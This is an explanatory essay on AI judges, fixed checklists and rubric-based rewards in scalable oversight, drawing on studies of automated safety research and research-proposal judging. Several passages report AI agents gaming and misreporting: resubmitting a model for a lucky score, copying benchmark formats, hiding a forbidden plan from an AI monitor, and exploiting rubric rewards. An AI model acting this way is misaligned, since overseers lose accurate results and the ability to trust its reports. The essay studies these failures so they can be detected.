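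On average across the five models, this lowered the share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. But the software used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs were known to pass. Most operators have less complete tests, so they will probably see a smaller improvement.

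Many findings are too vague to test. Dong examined 20 programs that the reviewer had flagged even though they had passed all their tests. He used software to extract example inputs from the findings and compare each program's output with a reference solution's. Two programs gave different outputs, so those findings may have been real. Nine matched the reference on every input. For the other nine, the findings contained no usable input, so running the code could neither confirm nor refute them.

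A test can also wrongly confirm a problem. In Agarwal's search of another encryption library, wolfSSL, a test seemed to confirm that the library leaked secret information, but the test had detected a value it had computed itself.

Ordinary software can check some claims, but it finds only the kinds of error it was written to detect. In Dong's study of scientific results, a program compared each reported number with its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their sources and none of the 74 error-free examples, but it missed all 25 results that were wrong in the same way in every file. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct value from the code, though two of these findings relied on mistaken calculations.

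## Fixed checklists in scalable oversight

Running the code can show whether a reported bug is real, but no quick test can show whether a long security analysis is sound or a safety research project is worth doing. One way to oversee such work is to have an AI judge apply a fixed checklist that people supervise. Supporters argue that a short list is easier for people to check than a long judgment, that people can trace and appeal a verdict based on fixed criteria, and that consistent verdicts make better training signals.

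### Checking a short list

Suppose an AI judge writes two pages on why the order page is safe to merge. To check this, a person has to follow the whole argument. If the judge instead answers four questions and quotes a line of code for each, the person can check each answer separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* includes this kind of independent checking in its definition of a rubric, and argues that a single overall score shows little about why a model succeeded or failed.

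A fixed checklist also makes spot checks easy. If the judge answers 5% of the questions wrongly, a person who checks 60 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

The main objection to fixed checklists is that the hard part of the judgment moves into the list, as it did in clinical examinations. Spot checks of the answers cannot reveal that a question is missing from the list. The hand-written security checklist that Asgari and colleagues tested missed all 12 omissions that its author had not foreseen. A single question can also be as hard as the judgment it replaces. For example, few people could check the answer to "Does the encryption resist every known attack?"

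Supporters can reply that gaps are easier to notice in a list than in a judge's unstated standards. An expert can read the four questions once, ask what is missing, and improve thousands of later reviews. This works best when experts already know how the work tends to go wrong, as they do for web pages but much less so for new kinds of AI system.

### Tracing and appealing a verdict

If the judge rejects a change because of one "no" on the checklist, the programmer can dispute that answer by pointing to the line of code that proves it wrong. An overall verdict without a checklist gives the programmer no specific answer to dispute. If the checklist question itself was faulty, the team can find every other change that failed because of it and recompute those verdicts without running the judge again.

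However, people who audit a checklist by reading it may miss the effect of a small edit. Asgari and colleagues describe a study by Ding et al. (2026) in which edits that kept a rubric's criteria and passed standard validation could still shift a judge's preferences in the target domains by up to 27.9%. The shift carried over into the alignment of other models. On the shop's checklist, for example, someone might change "Does it keep passwords out of log files?" to "Does it handle passwords safely, for instance by keeping them out of log files?" The new wording looks like a clarification, but it lets the judge fail a page for other password problems.

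Locking the checklist, as RULERS does, prevents unnoticed edits. For deliberate edits, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same work and have a person read every case where the verdict changes. Ding et al.'s result suggests that this work should come from the domain where the judge will be used, since an edit may look harmless in other domains. The same comparison can catch drift when a model revises its own checklist.

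### Stable verdicts as a training signal

Developers also use checklist verdicts as rewards. In a common training method called GRPO, a model writes several answers to a question and a judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Random errors do limited harm in training, which averages over many verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound answers and 10% of flawed ones, and its errors are independent. Given one answer of each kind, it rewards only the sound one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and only the flawed one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In the other 18% of cases, the two rewards are equal. Training is slower than with a perfect judge, but it still favors sound answers on average.

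In training, a consistent error by the judge is worse than a random one. If the judge passes every answer that confidently claims to have run the tests, the model learns to make that claim, and learns it more efficiently if the judge is more repeatable. Supporters of fixed checklists can reply that a developer can find and correct a consistent error, but this requires comparing the judge's verdicts with correct ones.

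A judge's scores can also be too uniform to train on. If all eight answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. A checklist of four equally weighted yes-or-no questions has only five possible totals, so some of the eight answers must tie. Scoring each question from 0 to 10 allows 41 totals.

A judge's ability to tell answers apart can matter more than its accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training on scores usually produced better models than training on true-or-false verdicts, and this advantage came from the stronger of two judges. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models.

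| Judge used in training | Effect of using scores on the judge's accuracy | Comparisons in which scores trained the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

The stronger judge was less accurate when it gave scores, but the models it trained that way were usually better. Scores reduced tied answers in all eight training set-ups, which probably explains part of the gain. Fewer ties cannot explain all of it, because scores also reduced ties for the weaker judge, whose trained models usually did no better.

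In another comparison, accuracy and training results mostly agreed. The most accurate format in most settings, a verdict followed by a critique, also trained the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. Its advantage was largest with the weaker judge.

The differences between trained models were often under two points on a scale from 0 to 100, and some were within the variation between runs. The final grader was also one of the three models whose majority vote defined a correct verdict, so both measures partly depend on its judgments. Still, a developer choosing a judge for training should compare judges by the models trained with them as well as by their accuracy on a fixed test set.

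### When the checklist becomes a target

A judge's rare mistakes can become common when its verdicts are used to train a model. Suppose 1% of the model's answers have a flaw that the judge always misses. In a training round with 1,000 questions and eight answers to each, the judge will wrongly reward about 80 answers. If those answers score above their group's average, the flaw will be more common in the next round. The model gradually learns what the judge accepts from the rewards, even if it never sees the checklist.

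Training can also make a model neglect whatever the list leaves out. Suppose good work must meet ten requirements and the checklist covers six. The invented numbers below show how the score can keep rising after the work has started to get worse.

| | Listed requirements met | Unlisted requirements met | Requirements met out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 7.0 |
| After some training | 95% | 50% | 7.7 |
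| After more training | 99% | 20% | 6.7 |

Asgari and colleagues cite two studies of how rubric rewards can go wrong. In one, models could exploit criteria that combined several demands by meeting only some of them. In the other, rubrics written by a model could reward dishonest answers to questions that had no answer. Peng and colleagues found that judges often accept work that meets only part of a requirement, which helps explain the first problem. Splitting a compound criterion into separate questions should help. The second problem is harder to fix because the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing.

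Heavy users may notice the effects of training against rubrics. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression and does not establish that such training was the cause.

A stricter judge rewards fewer flawed answers, which is one reason to tolerate more false alarms in training, as OpenAI does. But false alarms also affect what a model learns. The generated security checklist failed accurate reports for giving no advice, so a model trained on it would learn to add advice that nobody had requested.

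### Held-out criteria and new human labels

To detect neglect, a developer can keep some criteria out of training and use them only for testing. In the example above, the checklist score rises from 70% to 99%, but a test on the other four requirements would show a fall from 70% to 20%.

Held-out criteria are no longer an independent test if the developer uses them to choose a model, for example by testing 20 trained models and keeping the one with the best held-out score. Their writers may also have overlooked the same problems as the writers of the training checklist.

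New human labels can reveal problems that are on neither list. People read a sample of the trained model's latest answers, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and decide which are good. The sample has to be recent because training changes the kinds of mistakes a model makes, so older labels may not include the flaws the judge now misses. If about 10% of the answers the judge passed are flawed, a random sample of 100 passed answers measures this share to within about six percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about three.

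Relabelling works only if people can recognize good work. People can do this for many coding tasks, given enough time, but on harder oversight tasks experts may disagree almost as often as they agree.

### Safety problems that have a measure

AI agents already do well at reducing problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and trying ways to retrain a small open model and sharing their results.

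Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which works like a strict pass rule. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore could not succeed by improving on the easy benchmarks alone. When they optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

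The researchers also held out a benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the original model on this benchmark. Because the researchers also used it to choose which methods to test further, they needed a test that had played no part in that choice. They used Petri, in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and an AI judge scores the model's worst behaviour against a written rubric. The chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison, but they did not eliminate the problems. In two tests on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

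The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of about 150 scored methods.

Even in this carefully designed study, a fixed pass rule missed some damage to capabilities. A method failed the capability check only if the trained model scored below the original by more than the margin of error. On a test of following exact instructions, scores fell for all ten selected methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten still passed because the test's 200 questions were too few to reliably detect drops of that size. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capabilities are unchanged.

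A monitor and a second review confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Lucky reruns were the only kind of cheating that got a method into the top three for its problem. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or hid a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that checked their code. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the average, which is a good reason to want repeatable scores whenever someone is optimizing against them.

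### Choosing between research proposals

Agents can work on deception in this way only because someone has decided that it matters and built tests for it. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate tasks with an easily checked numerical result even to an untrusted AI, but still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Some questions are hard to express as a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

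*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges can make this kind of choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone, and then revised their scores after discussing the proposals with a partner. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Other experts' scores matched the researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

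The AI judges received the same written rubric as the human researchers. In the standard test, they also had to predict the choice of one particular researcher, with instructions to ignore their own taste. They wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then gave a probability. Baig and colleagues varied these instructions for several models:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric | Rubric and examples of experts' scores |
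|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% |

All five judges did better with the rubric than without it, though Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained only one or two points. When the researchers instead asked for the judges' own opinions, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and overtook Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. With only 92 pairs, chance could easily move a score by five points, so the ranking of judges is unreliable. The gap between judges and experts is also uncertain. When the researchers removed the four proposals that appeared most often, 52 pairs remained, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and experts about 70%.

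In a November 2026 rerun, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

The judges made some errors because they did not follow an instruction. Each proposal answered a research question, and the rubric told readers to judge the proposal's content, not how well it answered the question. When two proposals answered the same question, the judges relied mainly on that question in 42% of their explanations. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, although this test had only 18 pairs. Removing misleading material from a judge's scope may therefore work better than telling the judge to ignore it.

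These results do not show that checklists fail on such tasks, because the rubric was a graded scale. A 5 meant a proposal worthy of a full-time safety researcher, and a 1 meant a typical idea from a language model. The reasons for the experts' own disagreements give a better idea of what a checklist could do. Before discussion, two experts agreed on only 53% of preferences, barely more than chance. The discussions revealed these causes:

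| Cause of disagreement | Share | What a checklist might do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% | Record the disagreement |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Impose one set of weights |
| One expert misread the proposal | 17% | Ask for specific facts from the text |
| One expert did not know of earlier work | 9% | Ask whether anyone has done this before |
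| Confusing text | 6% | Flag the unclear passage |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% | State whether this counts |
| Other | 19% | – |

A checklist could probably reduce the errors experts make because they misread something or lack knowledge. It could also make them agree on how much novelty should count, but only by setting the weight for them, and their agreement would not show that the weight was right. Experts cannot learn from any checklist how future AI systems will behave.

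A reader of the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the AI judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the AI judges could not search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. Both experts and judges might do better with more time and access to earlier papers.

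AI does much better at research decisions when experiments can show which ones worked. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human experts, who needed 2.3 times as much computing (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The contrast with the original *TASTE* experiment is consistent with this, although Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than the models tested there, and designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem.

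Many oversight tasks include both questions that an AI judge could check against a fixed list and questions that are left to people. For a safety research proposal, the judge could check whether the plan includes a comparison group and fits the budget, and whether it repeats published work. People would still decide whether the problem is important enough to study, and they could record their reasons and revisit them when the results arrive.
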